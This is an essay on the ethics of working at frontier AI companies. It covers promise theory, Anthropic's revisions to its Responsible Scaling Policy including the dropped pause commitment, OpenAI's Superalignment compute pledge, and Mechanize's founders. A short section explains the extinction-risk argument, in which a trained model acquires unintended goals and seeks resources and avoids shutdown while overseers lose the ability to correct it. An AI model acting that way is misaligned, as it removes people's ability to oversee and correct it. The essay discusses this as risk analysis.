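# When taking or keeping a job breaks a moral rule: broken commitments, stated principles and work on AI capabilities

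## The claim in dispute and the ideas it rests on

People who work at the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face two kinds of moral criticism. Some critics object to what the technology may do, including killing everyone. Others object to conduct that would be wrong in any trade, such as a company dropping a commitment, an executive saying in public what he does not believe, or a researcher taking the kind of job he used to condemn. People who disagree completely about the dangers of AI can still agree about a dropped commitment, but they find it much harder to agree on whether merely holding a job at such a company is the same kind of wrong.

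Drake Thomas stated the distinction concisely in a comment on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. By October 2024, Thomas was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He was commenting on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), in which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged people who fear AI to say so plainly. Another reader wanted to go further and denounce the industry's staff as evil, and Thomas objected.

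### What the comment claims

Thomas thinks moral censure should be directed at specific acts, and he names three: companies going back on commitments, people taking roles or supporting positions that violate principles they have voiced, and people making cowardly statements that misreport their beliefs to win favour. Whether someone has done any of these doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, so a worker who thinks all talk of extinction is nonsense could still be guilty of all three. One identifies a broken commitment by comparing what a company undertook with what it did, and an insincere statement by comparing what a person said with what they thought.

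He also thinks it is fair to try to convince people that their work does harm and that they should quit, become whistleblowers or otherwise change course.

The disputed claim is about the job itself. He writes that for most of these people, "the mere choice of job title is usually not a deontology violation". A deontology violation is a breach of a moral rule that applies whatever the results. His reason is that they do not believe the work does the harm that critics see in it. Other readers immediately challenged this inference, arguing that ignorance does not always clear a person of responsibility.

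The word "usually" leaves room for exceptions, and Thomas gives one. He thinks working in most roles at OpenAI or Meta AI is by now probably "somewhat of a deontological violation", even for someone with a typical sceptic's view of extinction risk. He adds that the violation indicates ethical mediocrity rather than bankruptcy, but he does not say why it is a violation. The reason can hardly be extinction, which the sceptic does not expect, so it would have to be something else about those companies, perhaps their conduct. The remark is offhand, but it matters because Thomas concedes that taking or keeping a job can be wrong even for someone who does not share the critics' fears.

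Thomas works on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) because he thinks that doing so at Anthropic reduces existential risk on net. He puts the chance that this is a horrible mistake, immensely harmful to the world, at around 25%. That figure is not his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, and he offers no calculation for it. He thinks the same work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world. In an earlier comment, he described his reasoning as a long list of pros and cons without a single crisp story behind it. The list included safety research on more powerful models, the risk of leaks to other companies, and competition among American companies. Rivalry between the United States and China accounted for less than a tenth of his case.

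Thomas also acknowledges that he is an interested party. He holds Anthropic equity and has made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity. He believes that his social circle and a secure, high-status job bias him far more than the money does. More important for the argument, his defence of the ordinary employee does not straightforwardly cover him, because it rests on workers not believing in the harm, and he puts the chance of immense harm at one in four.

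### Results, rules and thresholds

The phrase "deontology violation" comes from an old dispute about what makes acts wrong. Consequentialists hold that an act is right when its results are at least as good as those of any alternative. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results than the alternatives. Philosophers call a rule against such an act a constraint, and forum writers often call it a "deontological bar".

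Suppose Ruth has promised to spend Saturday helping a neighbour move house. That morning, two students down the road ask for the same help. Ruth can see that helping them would do slightly more good, say 11 units rather than 10, even after subtracting the neighbour's disappointment and his later distrust of her. A consequentialist who judges acts one at a time has to say that Ruth should help the students. In practice, many consequentialists would advise her to keep the promise, because people who break promises for small gains tend to misjudge the gains, but that reason doesn't apply if her figures are correct. A deontologist can accept the figures and still tell her to help the neighbour.

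For the deontologist, the promise is a constraint on what Ruth may do, which is different from giving it extra weight, say 5 units, so that keeping it scores 15 against 11. Both views tell Ruth to keep her promise in this case, but they differ when she could save other people's promises by breaking her own. Suppose her brother and sister have each promised to help someone too, and neither can get there unless Ruth spends the day driving them. If kept promises are just very valuable, two are worth more than one, and Ruth should let the neighbour down. Under a constraint, she may not break her own promise merely so that more promises get kept overall.

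AI companies offer the same temptation on a larger scale. A researcher might mislead the public a little to keep a position where they could prevent much worse deception by others. On a consequentialist view, whether this is right depends only on whether the plan would work. If there is a constraint against misleading people, the researcher has violated it even if the plan works.

Few deontologists think Ruth must go on carrying boxes while a man lies trapped in a burning car across the street. Threshold deontologists account for this by saying that a constraint holds against small and even fairly large gains, but gives way once enough is at stake. If the threshold for Ruth's promise is 1,000 units, gains of 1 or 200 fall well short of it, while saving the man exceeds it. The standard complaint is that nobody can say why the threshold should be 1,000 rather than 900.

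With AI, the more pressing problem is that both sides can claim the stakes are high enough to override moral rules. A worker who thinks his work lowers the odds of extinction can say this about any ordinary rule, and a critic who thinks the work raises those odds can say it about any duty of loyalty or confidentiality that keeps the worker quiet. A constraint that lapses whenever someone sincerely believes humanity's future depends on breaking it will restrain very few of the people who hold such beliefs, and this argument is mostly about them.

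To assess Thomas's 25%, a consequentialist needs to know the sizes of the outcomes as well as their odds. Let H be the harm his work does if he is mistaken, and B the benefit if he is not. Both measure only the difference his own work makes, which is far smaller than extinction itself. With a 25% chance of H and at most a 75% chance of B, the work is worth doing in expectation only if H is less than three times B. If H is immense, B must be immense too, so his case has to rest on reducing existential risk and not on useful products alone. A deontologist might grant all of this and still ask whether anyone may impose a one-in-four chance of immense harm on people who never agreed to it, even for their own good.

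### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

Judging an act wrong is different from blaming the person who did it. Suppose Ruth receives a convincing but false message that the neighbour has put off his move to Sunday, so she goes to the students. She has failed to do what she promised, but nobody would blame her. If she missed the move because she never wrote the date down, she would get less sympathy. If she decides on Friday to let the neighbour down but he cancels first, she has not broken her promise, though her decision still reflects badly on her.

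Thomas makes claims about both persons and acts. His objection to the word "evil" is about persons. He thinks most employees fall somewhere between an unremarkable person with a vague story about doing good and a deeply principled one trying hard to improve the world. He even holds that working at an AI company takes less failure of character than working at a tobacco company, although its effects could be much worse. His claim about job titles is about the act, but he supports it with what the workers believe, and that kind of reason often excuses a person without making the act less wrong.

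Depending on the rule, a person's beliefs may determine whether they broke it, not just whether they are excused for breaking it. A liar has to believe that what he says is false, so someone who makes a sincere mistake has not lied. Belief has much less bearing on whether Ruth breaks her promise. If she goes to the students, she breaks it even if she is convinced that the neighbour will manage perfectly well without her. A rule against taking part in grave harm might resemble the rule against lying or the rule against breaking promises, and much of the disagreement over AI jobs is about which of the two it resembles.

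### What the companies do

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general AI systems of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. In pretraining, engineers feed a neural network enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust it until it predicts that material well. In post-training, they use further examples, ratings and practice tasks to turn the predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can carry out long jobs by itself. The company then tests the model, sells access to it, and uses the revenue and what it has learned to build the next one.

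Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful, for example through better training methods or more efficient use of computer chips. Safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying what happens inside them, and alignment, the attempt to make a system pursue the goals people intend. Some critics judge jobs by this distinction. On his *Shortform* page on LessWrong, Mikhail Samin tells readers to work on alignment at Anthropic if they must, but to do nothing there that advances capabilities.

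Pretraining falls clearly on one side of that line, but much other work does not. A method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and worth more to paying customers. In a May 2026 note, *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, Daniel Tan suspects that the companies hold a store of alignment research they can never publish because it is too close to commercial secrets about post-training. He is guessing from outside, but the guess is plausible if the two kinds of work share methods. Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character. One could call that safety work, but a model with a steadier character is probably also a better product, which brings in money for the next round of training.

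### Why people inside the companies fear extinction

Existential risk is the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. It may seem odd that people who build AI take this risk seriously and keep building it. Their reasons for fearing it are easier to explain than their reasons for continuing.

Training strengthens whatever internal tendencies score well, rather than giving a model goals that engineers have written line by line. These tendencies may differ from what the engineers wanted once the model meets situations unlike its training. A model with almost any long-term aim would have some reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. The people overseeing it can notice and correct the fault while it is weaker than they are, but they may not be able to later.

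Success with early systems might not carry over to later ones, either. Thomas has outlined how methods that align an AI roughly as intelligent as a human genius could fail for a vastly more intelligent one. Human judgements guide the system, but some of what people value is lost in the process. He thinks this loss might be tolerable when the system is one step removed from human oversight but very risky when it is ten steps removed.

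Anthropic itself voices the worry in a document for Claude that Thomas quotes. It says two of the biggest risk factors for a global catastrophe are AI whose goals differ from those that more careful development would have produced, and AI deliberately built to serve a narrow group. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises the worry too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalls a scene from the film *Contact* in which a scientist says she would ask an alien civilisation how it got through its technological adolescence without destroying itself. He thinks the question fits humanity's present position with AI.

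People who have studied the danger disagree widely about its size. Soares mentions disputes between people who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 90% and people who put it at about 25%, and a commenter on his post reported meeting educated sceptics who put it at 1% or below. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, report that critics tell them their work will destroy the world, a charge they reject. The same company may employ people who have never taken the danger seriously, people who have examined the case and rejected it, and people who accept it and work on capabilities anyway. Thomas's remark about job titles fits the first two groups better than the third, though even for them it matters how carefully they have examined the case.

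Each of his three examples of plain wrongdoing needs some care, though they look like the easy cases. When does a company's published policy become a commitment others may hold it to, and when has the company only reported its plans? May someone take up work they once condemned if they have honestly changed their mind? How far may an employee shade or withhold the truth before tact becomes deceit?

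The job itself is harder to judge. If a worker honestly doesn't believe the work is harmful, does that make it permissible, or does it at most excuse the worker? May someone who does believe it is harmful take the job in order to reduce the harm? Perhaps there is a separate rule against helping to build something that could kill everyone, whatever good one hopes to do along the way. And if some of this work is wrong, or becomes wrong while a person is doing it, that person has to decide when to refuse a task, when to object or resign, and when they may, or even must, disclose what they know outside the company.

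## When a company goes back on a commitment

It can be hard to establish that an AI company has broken a commitment, even though this looks like the easiest to establish of the three wrongs Drake Thomas named. AI companies publish policies that they call commitments while reserving the right to rewrite them, and their staff may describe those policies more firmly than the text warrants. Whether a rewrite breaks a commitment depends on what other people could fairly expect, so it helps to start with why breaking a promise wrongs anyone.

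### Why breaking a promise wrongs someone

Ruth promised to help her neighbour move house on Saturday, and her words alone made it wrong to spend the day elsewhere. David Hume found this so strange that he compared it to transubstantiation, the doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into the body of Christ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), he explained promising as a human convention. He thought people notice that they all gain from being able to count on each other's word, so they keep their promises out of self-interest and in time come to feel this as a duty.

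John Rawls argued that fairness requires people to follow the rules of an institution if it is just and they have willingly taken its benefits. The central rule of the convention of promising is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X, unless certain excusing conditions hold. Ruth benefits from living among people who keep their word, so she is free-riding on them if she breaks hers whenever it suits her.

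T. M. Scanlon objected that this account picks out the wrong victim. It implies that Ruth wrongs everyone who uses the practice, but the neighbour standing among his boxes has a complaint that nobody else has. On Scanlon's view, she wrongs him because she deliberately led him to count on her. His Principle F sets out when doing so creates an obligation. In Ruth's case, the conditions are:

1. Ruth voluntarily and intentionally leads the neighbour to expect that she will help, unless he agrees to her not helping.
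2. She knows that he wants to be assured of this.
3. She acts in order to assure him, and has good reason to think she has succeeded.
4. He knows that she has these intentions and beliefs.
5. She intends him to know this, and knows that he does.
6. He knows that she has this knowledge and intention.

If all six conditions hold, Ruth must help unless she has a special justification for not helping or the neighbour releases her. The last three conditions ensure that both of them openly recognise the assurance. If the neighbour had only overheard Ruth telling her brother about her plans for Saturday, he might have been just as confident that she would help, but she would not have promised him anything.

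Principle F requires Ruth to do what she said. Scanlon's principles for people who raise expectations without giving this kind of assurance are less demanding. According to the course notes in Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a person can sometimes satisfy them by warning that the expectation is mistaken. A company that has only reported its plans can therefore meet its obligation by announcing a change in good time, but one that has given an assurance is still obliged to do what it said.

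Principle F has its own problems. The neighbour's best reason to trust Ruth is her obligation, yet on Scanlon's account she has none until he trusts her. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace avoid this circle by combining the two accounts. The shared practice gives the neighbour a reason to trust Ruth, and his betrayed trust explains why she wrongs him in particular. Scanlon also discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If obligations depend on expectations, this friend would seem to owe nothing, which can't be right. Likewise, a company cannot escape its commitments by becoming known for dropping them.

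### Promises, plans and impressions

Ruth might have promised to come only if her back was better by Saturday, in which case she owes nothing if it isn't. A conditional promise is still a promise, but the condition has to be one that the neighbour could know about. Ruth can't say on Friday night that she had always meant her promise to depend on the weather.

Or she might have said, "I'm planning to come on Saturday," which states an intention. If she meant it, she is free to change her mind, though she should tell the neighbour promptly if she knows he is arranging his day around her.

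In a third case, Ruth says nothing to him herself but hears him tell the removal firm that she has promised to help, and she keeps quiet because she enjoys his gratitude. She has made no promise, but she has knowingly let him go on believing something false, and if he sends the firm away because of it, she is partly to blame. Her excuse that she never promised gets weaker the longer she benefits from his mistake.

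Company policies with amendment clauses are harder to classify. Suppose Ruth belongs to a club whose rules oblige members to help each other move, and whose committee may change the rules. She knew when she joined that the details might change, so she can't complain if the committee raises the limit on boxes. But if it abolishes the duty to help the day before she moves, she will feel cheated, and pointing to the clause is a poor reply. If the committee could change the rules in any way it liked, they would be like the promise "I'll come unless I decide not to", which commits nobody to anything. So if the club's rules were a commitment, there must have been some limit on how the committee could fairly change them.

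An obligation can also lapse. The neighbour can release Ruth from her promise, but her own family can't vote to release her. A promise also ends when a condition stated in it fails. Changed circumstances are less clear. Ruth is excused if a flood closes the road, but not if she gets a better invitation, because people ask for promises to protect themselves in case the other person later finds something better to do. A change doesn't cancel a promise if both of them could see it coming and the promise was meant to withstand it.

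Sometimes a promise is outweighed but still in force. If Ruth breaks her promise to the neighbour so that she can pull a man from a burning car, she does the right thing, but she still owes the neighbour an explanation and perhaps her help on Sunday. A company that drops a commitment because it thinks the stakes require it is at best in a similar position.

### The pause commitment of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It covered catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American system for handling dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. It classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example,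 it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks.

Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for the relevant level. It would test models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and also every three months. If a test indicated that a model might be close to the next level, and the security for that level was not in place, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the model was close, training would not resume until the safeguards existed. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

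Anthropic presented the pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as something it would keep to whatever others did. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's call for such policies, it wrote that it was adopting the RSP "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable feature. In a footnote to the RSP, it rejected the excuse that rival models were just as dangerous, arguing that accepting it would lead to a race to the bottom.

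An amendment clause in the same document let the board of directors change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help govern the company. Anthropic would publish changes before putting them into effect, and it expected most to be incremental. It could imagine substantially loosening the policy in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state acting so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments and with as much public explanation as possible.

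Much of the later argument is about how to read these two parts together. A reader who concentrates on the clause sees a first draft of a new kind of policy, with plain notice that it would evolve. One who concentrates on the pause sees a firm undertaking with a narrow and demanding exception. The second reading seems better to me—

though only just—because there would have been little point in spelling out the emergency exception so carefully if the board could drop the pause for ordinary reasons of competition.

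### The edits of October 2024 and May 2025

In 2023, Anthropic had also committed to defining its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that guardrails for the next model would always exist before the company built it. In October 2024, it rewrote the policy and replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. It explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that fixed tests could miss new risks. The same revision lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and downgraded a threshold for AI systems that can copy themselves and survive unaided to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing.

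Critics complained that Anthropic trained ASL-3 models without first defining the ASL-4 warning signs. They also objected that it had weakened its ASL-3 rules against theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that the rules no longer covered employees with access to them. Anthropic made that change in May 2025, the same month it first put its ASL-3 protections into force. The timing looks bad, but putting a standard into force is also when one would expect engineers to find out what it requires. Carlsmith had not looked into either change in detail, but thought both might have been reasonable. He took them to show how little one can rely on voluntary policies that a company can revise by its own procedure.

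The promise about ASL-4 tests is the clearer of the two cases because it was specific and had a deadline. Anthropic may well have found a better way of testing, but outsiders could check its conduct against the 2023 text, and the replacement left more to the company's judgement.

Neither revision changed the commitment to pause, at least as Anthropic described it. In the opening lines of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It used the same words in March 2025 and again in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, nine months before the company abandoned the commitment.

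The second version did, however, widen the exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would press the American government to regulate. Anyone who read the footnote had reason to think that the pause now depended partly on competitors.

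### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It keeps its existing ASL-3 protections, but the stronger security needed to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. In place of the old pause, Anthropic commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

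An appendix gives the conditions under which the company will still delay. They concern "highly capable" models, and the working test for these is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It will also make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival has, if it could do so at similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay for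 this.

That leaves out the case people worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The policy then doesn't require Anthropic to delay, however dangerous it thinks its own model is. Anthropic may still choose to, and it made clear in the later version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, still had an appendix on competitors.

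Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore changed the policy in advance, rather than claiming that an exception in the old one had been triggered.

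The problem is real, but Anthropic already faced it in 2023, when it had rivals, described its policy as unilateral and, in a footnote, rejected their conduct as an excuse. The prospect of regulation had changed since then. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had hoped that company policies would help to build support for strict rules covering everyone, and says there has been much less political will than he hoped. That is a good reason to wish the company had promised less, but a weaker reason to think the promise has lapsed, because the 2023 policy did not make the pause conditional on governments passing such rules.

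The other reason is that the old policy encouraged the company to fool itself. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger a pause lasting years, staff would be under pressure to find that it hadn't. According to Karnofsky, the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security ready by then without stopping or nearly stopping. Any rule that heavily penalizes an honest finding creates some of this pressure. Having outsiders make the finding could reduce it, but Karnofsky thought the requirements themselves were a mistake for a company acting alone.

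### Could the policy always be revised?

Karnofsky argues that nobody should have taken the first version as fixed. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's original proposal included escape clauses for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. He expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and would never have agreed that only the details could change. He does wish the original RSP had not given such a strong impression of unilateral commitment.

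Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him otherwise. On more than a dozen occasions, they said that the RSP bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. These conversations arose because he was accusing Anthropic of breaking an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities. Many of the employees denied that there had been such a promise, but said that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. The most they said about revision was that Anthropic would improve the policy as it learned more. Habryka exempts Karnofsky from the complaint because he found Karnofsky clear and consistent on the point throughout.

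Karnofsky is defending his own work as an employee, and Habryka is a long-standing critic recalling private conversations, but both could be right about what they said and heard. The people who designed the policy may have expected to revise it while many of their colleagues took it as a binding promise.

The amendment clause is a fair answer to someone who knew the policy only from its text, because they could read there that the board could change it and, from late 2024, could also read the footnote about rivals. It is a much weaker answer to someone whom an employee had assured that the company would be bound. Under Principle F, the speaker's obligation depends on the expectation they set out to create, and Habryka's informants meant him to expect a pause if its conditions arose, rather than to expect that Anthropic would follow whatever policy it had at the time.

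Anthropic kept describing the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy without safeguards. An engineer chatting at a party can't bind the company to most contracts, and that would be a good defense if the company had been saying something different in public. Williams and Freund, who broadly accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, still think it gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it. At the least, Anthropic let that impression stand, and for people who received personal assurances, this came close to breaking a promise.

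It is unclear how many such people there are. Some critics say that researchers chose careers partly because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky guesses that there is some truth in this, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, or who changed their plans as a result. On Scanlon's view, people can have a complaint even if they lost nothing, because they wanted the assurance itself. A reliance theorist such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, who sees a promise as an invitation to plan around it, would want evidence that people had made such plans. On either view, people have less to complain about if they always assumed that Anthropic would never pause, as Williams and Freund more or less did.

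On the practice account, the rest of the public also has a complaint. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar policies since 2023. If the first company to write such a policy can withdraw its central commitment as an ordinary revision, people have less reason to believe the others, including those that intend to keep their commitments.

Nobody released Anthropic from its commitment to pause. Board approval and consultation with the Trust guard against hasty changes, but the company made its commitment to the public, not to either body. Anthropic did give notice by publishing its reasons on the day the change took effect, before any pause had fallen due. That is better than keeping a commitment on paper and ignoring it when the time comes, which is why Williams and Freund prefer it. Notice lets people adjust what they do next, but it can't make up for the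 years someone spent at the company because of the old policy. What such an employee should do now depends on when it is right to object or resign.

### The frontier, and reticence that gave way

Habryka was referring to an earlier promise that Anthropic would not push the frontier, meaning that it would not release or build systems more capable than its rivals' best. Carlsmith accepts that there is some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had committed to this. He also accepts that the company's public statements suggested reluctance to push the frontier, and that this probably gave it credibility with people worried about safety. Anthropic later did compete at the frontier.

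Carlsmith thinks that if Anthropic broke a commitment, that was bad and is a reason to trust the company less. But he points out that Anthropic had made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, which suggests that its reluctance was real, even if other considerations could outweigh it. He argues that benefiting from real reluctance that is later outweighed is different from breaking a promise.

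He is right that they are different. A company may sincerely say that it would rather not speed up a race, without promising to stay out of it, and later decide that it must compete. The sacrifices the company made also count against the harshest interpretation, that it only pretended to be reluctant from the start.

But they don't show that there was no promise. Most people who break promises meant them when they made them. If Ruth turns down two invitations to keep Saturday free and then accepts a third, her earlier refusals show that she was sincere, but they don't release her from her promise. Whether there was a promise depends on what Anthropic's founders said to the investors, and whether they knew that the investors wanted an assurance before investing. Principle F applies if the founders knew this and deliberately gave an assurance, however reluctant they were to compete, but not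 if they only described their attitude.

Even in the second case, Anthropic may have owed those people a warning. Once it knew that its reluctance was weakening, and that supporters were still backing it because of that reluctance, it should have told them. Carlsmith's distinction answers the charge of promise-breaking well, but it does not cover a failure to warn. Whether any particular statement was misleading when it was made is a separate question about honesty.

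The two disputes are also connected. If Habryka's account is accurate, employees answered complaints about the vague earlier assurance by pointing to the RSP as the real commitment. Anyone who accepted that answer in 2023 or 2024 later saw the company withdraw the RSP's central commitment too.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It also made its best-known safety pledge, which was to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this effort over the next four years.

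OpenAI promised less than it seemed to. Twenty per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount, so if the company's computing power grew tenfold, the pledge would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't specify in the announcement how much the team would get in any given year.

In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. On a strict reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to provide the promised amount, and could count alignment work by other teams towards it. That would be a weak defence to a researcher who joined because of the announcement and then couldn't get enough computing power to run an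 experiment.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI attached no amendment procedure to its pledge and stated no exception. If Fortune's sources are right, it also gave no public notice that it was falling short. OpenAI's is therefore a simpler case of a commitment not kept, but the evidence about what it delivered is weaker than the evidence about what Anthropic changed. Anyone can see Anthropic's changes by comparing successive versions of its policy.

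The table scores each case from 0 to 2 on how strongly each feature supports the charge of a broken commitment. A 2 under "notice", for instance, means people got little or no warning. The scores are rough judgements and should not be added up, because a valid release would end the obligation whatever the other scores.

| Case | Wording | Addressee | Reliance | Conditions | Notice | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
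| Anthropic's pause, dropped February 2026 | 2: "commit to pause" | 1: the public; 2 for people whom staff assured personally | 1: plausible, few documented cases | 1: no exception triggered, but the policy was open to amendment | 1: announced on the day, before any pause was due | 2: none |
| ASL-4 tests before ASL-3 training, replaced October 2024 | 2: specific, with a deadline | 1: the public | 0: little evidence | 1: open to amendment | 1: new policy published before the deadline | 2: none |
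| ASL-3 security rules, narrowed May 2025 | 1: a standard whose scope was open to dispute | 1: the public | 0: little evidence | 1: open to amendment | 2: changed in the month the rules came into force | 2: none |
| Anthropic not pushing the frontier | 0: reluctance, unless investors heard more | 2: early investors, if they received an assurance | 1: plausible for investors and supporters | 1: unclear | 1: unclear | 1: investors could have given it; unknown |
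| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | 2: a stated share of a fixed amount | 1: the public and possible recruits | 1: plausible for researchers who joined | 1: no exceptions, but four years to deliver | 2: no known warning before the team closed | 2: none known |

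## Taking a job that contradicts principles one has stated

Drake Thomas also criticizes people who take jobs that violate principles they have stated. These people may not have promised anyone anything. A researcher who spent years writing that companies shouldn't build advanced AI, and then joined a company that does, has acted against an opinion, and people are allowed to change their opinions. So it isn't obvious why anyone else should have a complaint.

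### Inconsistency, weakness, hypocrisy and betrayal

Suppose Ruth has told her friends for years that no decent person would work for a payday lender, a firm that makes small loans at very high interest. Then she takes a job at one.

She may have changed her mind, perhaps after reading that people who can't get payday loans go to loan sharks instead. Her job would then fit her current views, even though it conflicts with what she used to say. There is nothing wrong with this kind of inconsistency, and anyone who learns from experience will eventually show it.

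Ruth may instead have taken the job at the lender because her rent was due, while still thinking it wrong. Philosophers have usually called this weakness of will, but Richard Holton uses the term for people who too readily give up a resolution they made in order to withstand temptation. On his account, Ruth could be weak-willed even if she has talked herself into believing that the lender does good. Similarly, a researcher who resolved as a student never to do capabilities work may be weak-willed if he first finds the case for it convincing in the week a job offer arrives, even if he is sincere.

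Ruth would be a hypocrite only if she did something more, such as continuing to condemn other people who work for payday lenders. R. Jay Wallace thinks hypocritical blame is wrong because it treats people as unequal. Ruth would be exempting herself from criticism that she still directed at others. Roger Crisp and Christopher Cowton also count pretence as hypocrisy, as when someone professes a principle mainly to look good. If Ruth meant what she said and has stopped saying it, she is not a hypocrite on either ground.

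Whether Ruth has betrayed anyone depends on what other people did because of her. Suppose a friend turned down the same job last year because Ruth persuaded her to, or a debt charity showed Ruth its plans because it thought she was on its side. The friend or the charity could have a complaint even if Ruth's change of mind was completely honest.

People might also say that Ruth lacks integrity. If integrity means sticking to one's commitments, any change of mind puts it in doubt. Cheshire Calhoun argues that integrity instead means standing by one's own best judgement among other people who are also trying to work out what is worth doing. On her view, Ruth should act on her new judgement, but she shouldn't treat her change of mind as a private matter, because her friends have been using her judgement to help form their own. An AI researcher who publishes an opinion about which jobs are acceptable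 is likewise offering it for others to use, and owes them some explanation if he drops it.

### Five questions to ask

These distinctions suggest a test for deciding whether someone has wronged anyone by taking a job:

1. What exactly did the person say? "AI could be dangerous" rules out hardly any jobs. "Nobody should work at these companies" rules out a good many, and "I will never work at one" is close to a promise.
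2. Who relied on it, and did the person know that they were relying on it?
3. What changed, the evidence or the incentives? Often both did, so it helps to know whether the new opinion came before the job offer.
4. Did the person announce the change and explain it, early enough for others to adjust?
5. Did the person keep benefits that came from the old position, such as grants, confidential information or a reputation for independence?

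If a person never said anything that the job contradicts, he hasn't violated a stated principle, although he may still have misled people in some other way. If he did say something the job contradicts, but evidence changed his mind and he said so openly, the change was honest, although he may still owe something to people who relied on him. Whether evidence or incentives changed his mind is the hardest question for outsiders to answer, and he may not be a reliable judge of it either.

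### Mechanize

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched a company, Mechanize, to enable "the full automation of the economy". All three came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that studies trends in AI and that Besiroglu had co-founded in 2022. According to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Barnett had already left Epoch, and the other two planned to stay for about another month.

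The company builds simulated workplaces where AI agents practise. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes imitation email inboxes, chat programs and code editors, where agents earn rewards for completing tasks and penalties for failing. This is capabilities work, though the founders did not expect quick success. Barnett thought it might take 10 to 20 years to produce agents that could do any job done on a computer, and the other two thought 20 to 30.

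Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, told Besiroglu that this was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI" and called him a traitor. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about extinction from AI, defended the word by alleging that Barnett had accepted money for AI safety work and was now using the results to do the opposite of what the funders wanted.

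The critics' case rested on where the three had worked and who had funded that work, rather than on anything they had said against speeding up AI. Epoch said on its website that it existed to "scrutinize the driving forces behind AI" and forecast the effects, which describes research. Barnett had openly doubted the usual arguments for AI risk. One listener thought everybody should have taken a podcast debate between him and Erdil as a warning, because they seemed to be laughing at those arguments towards the end.

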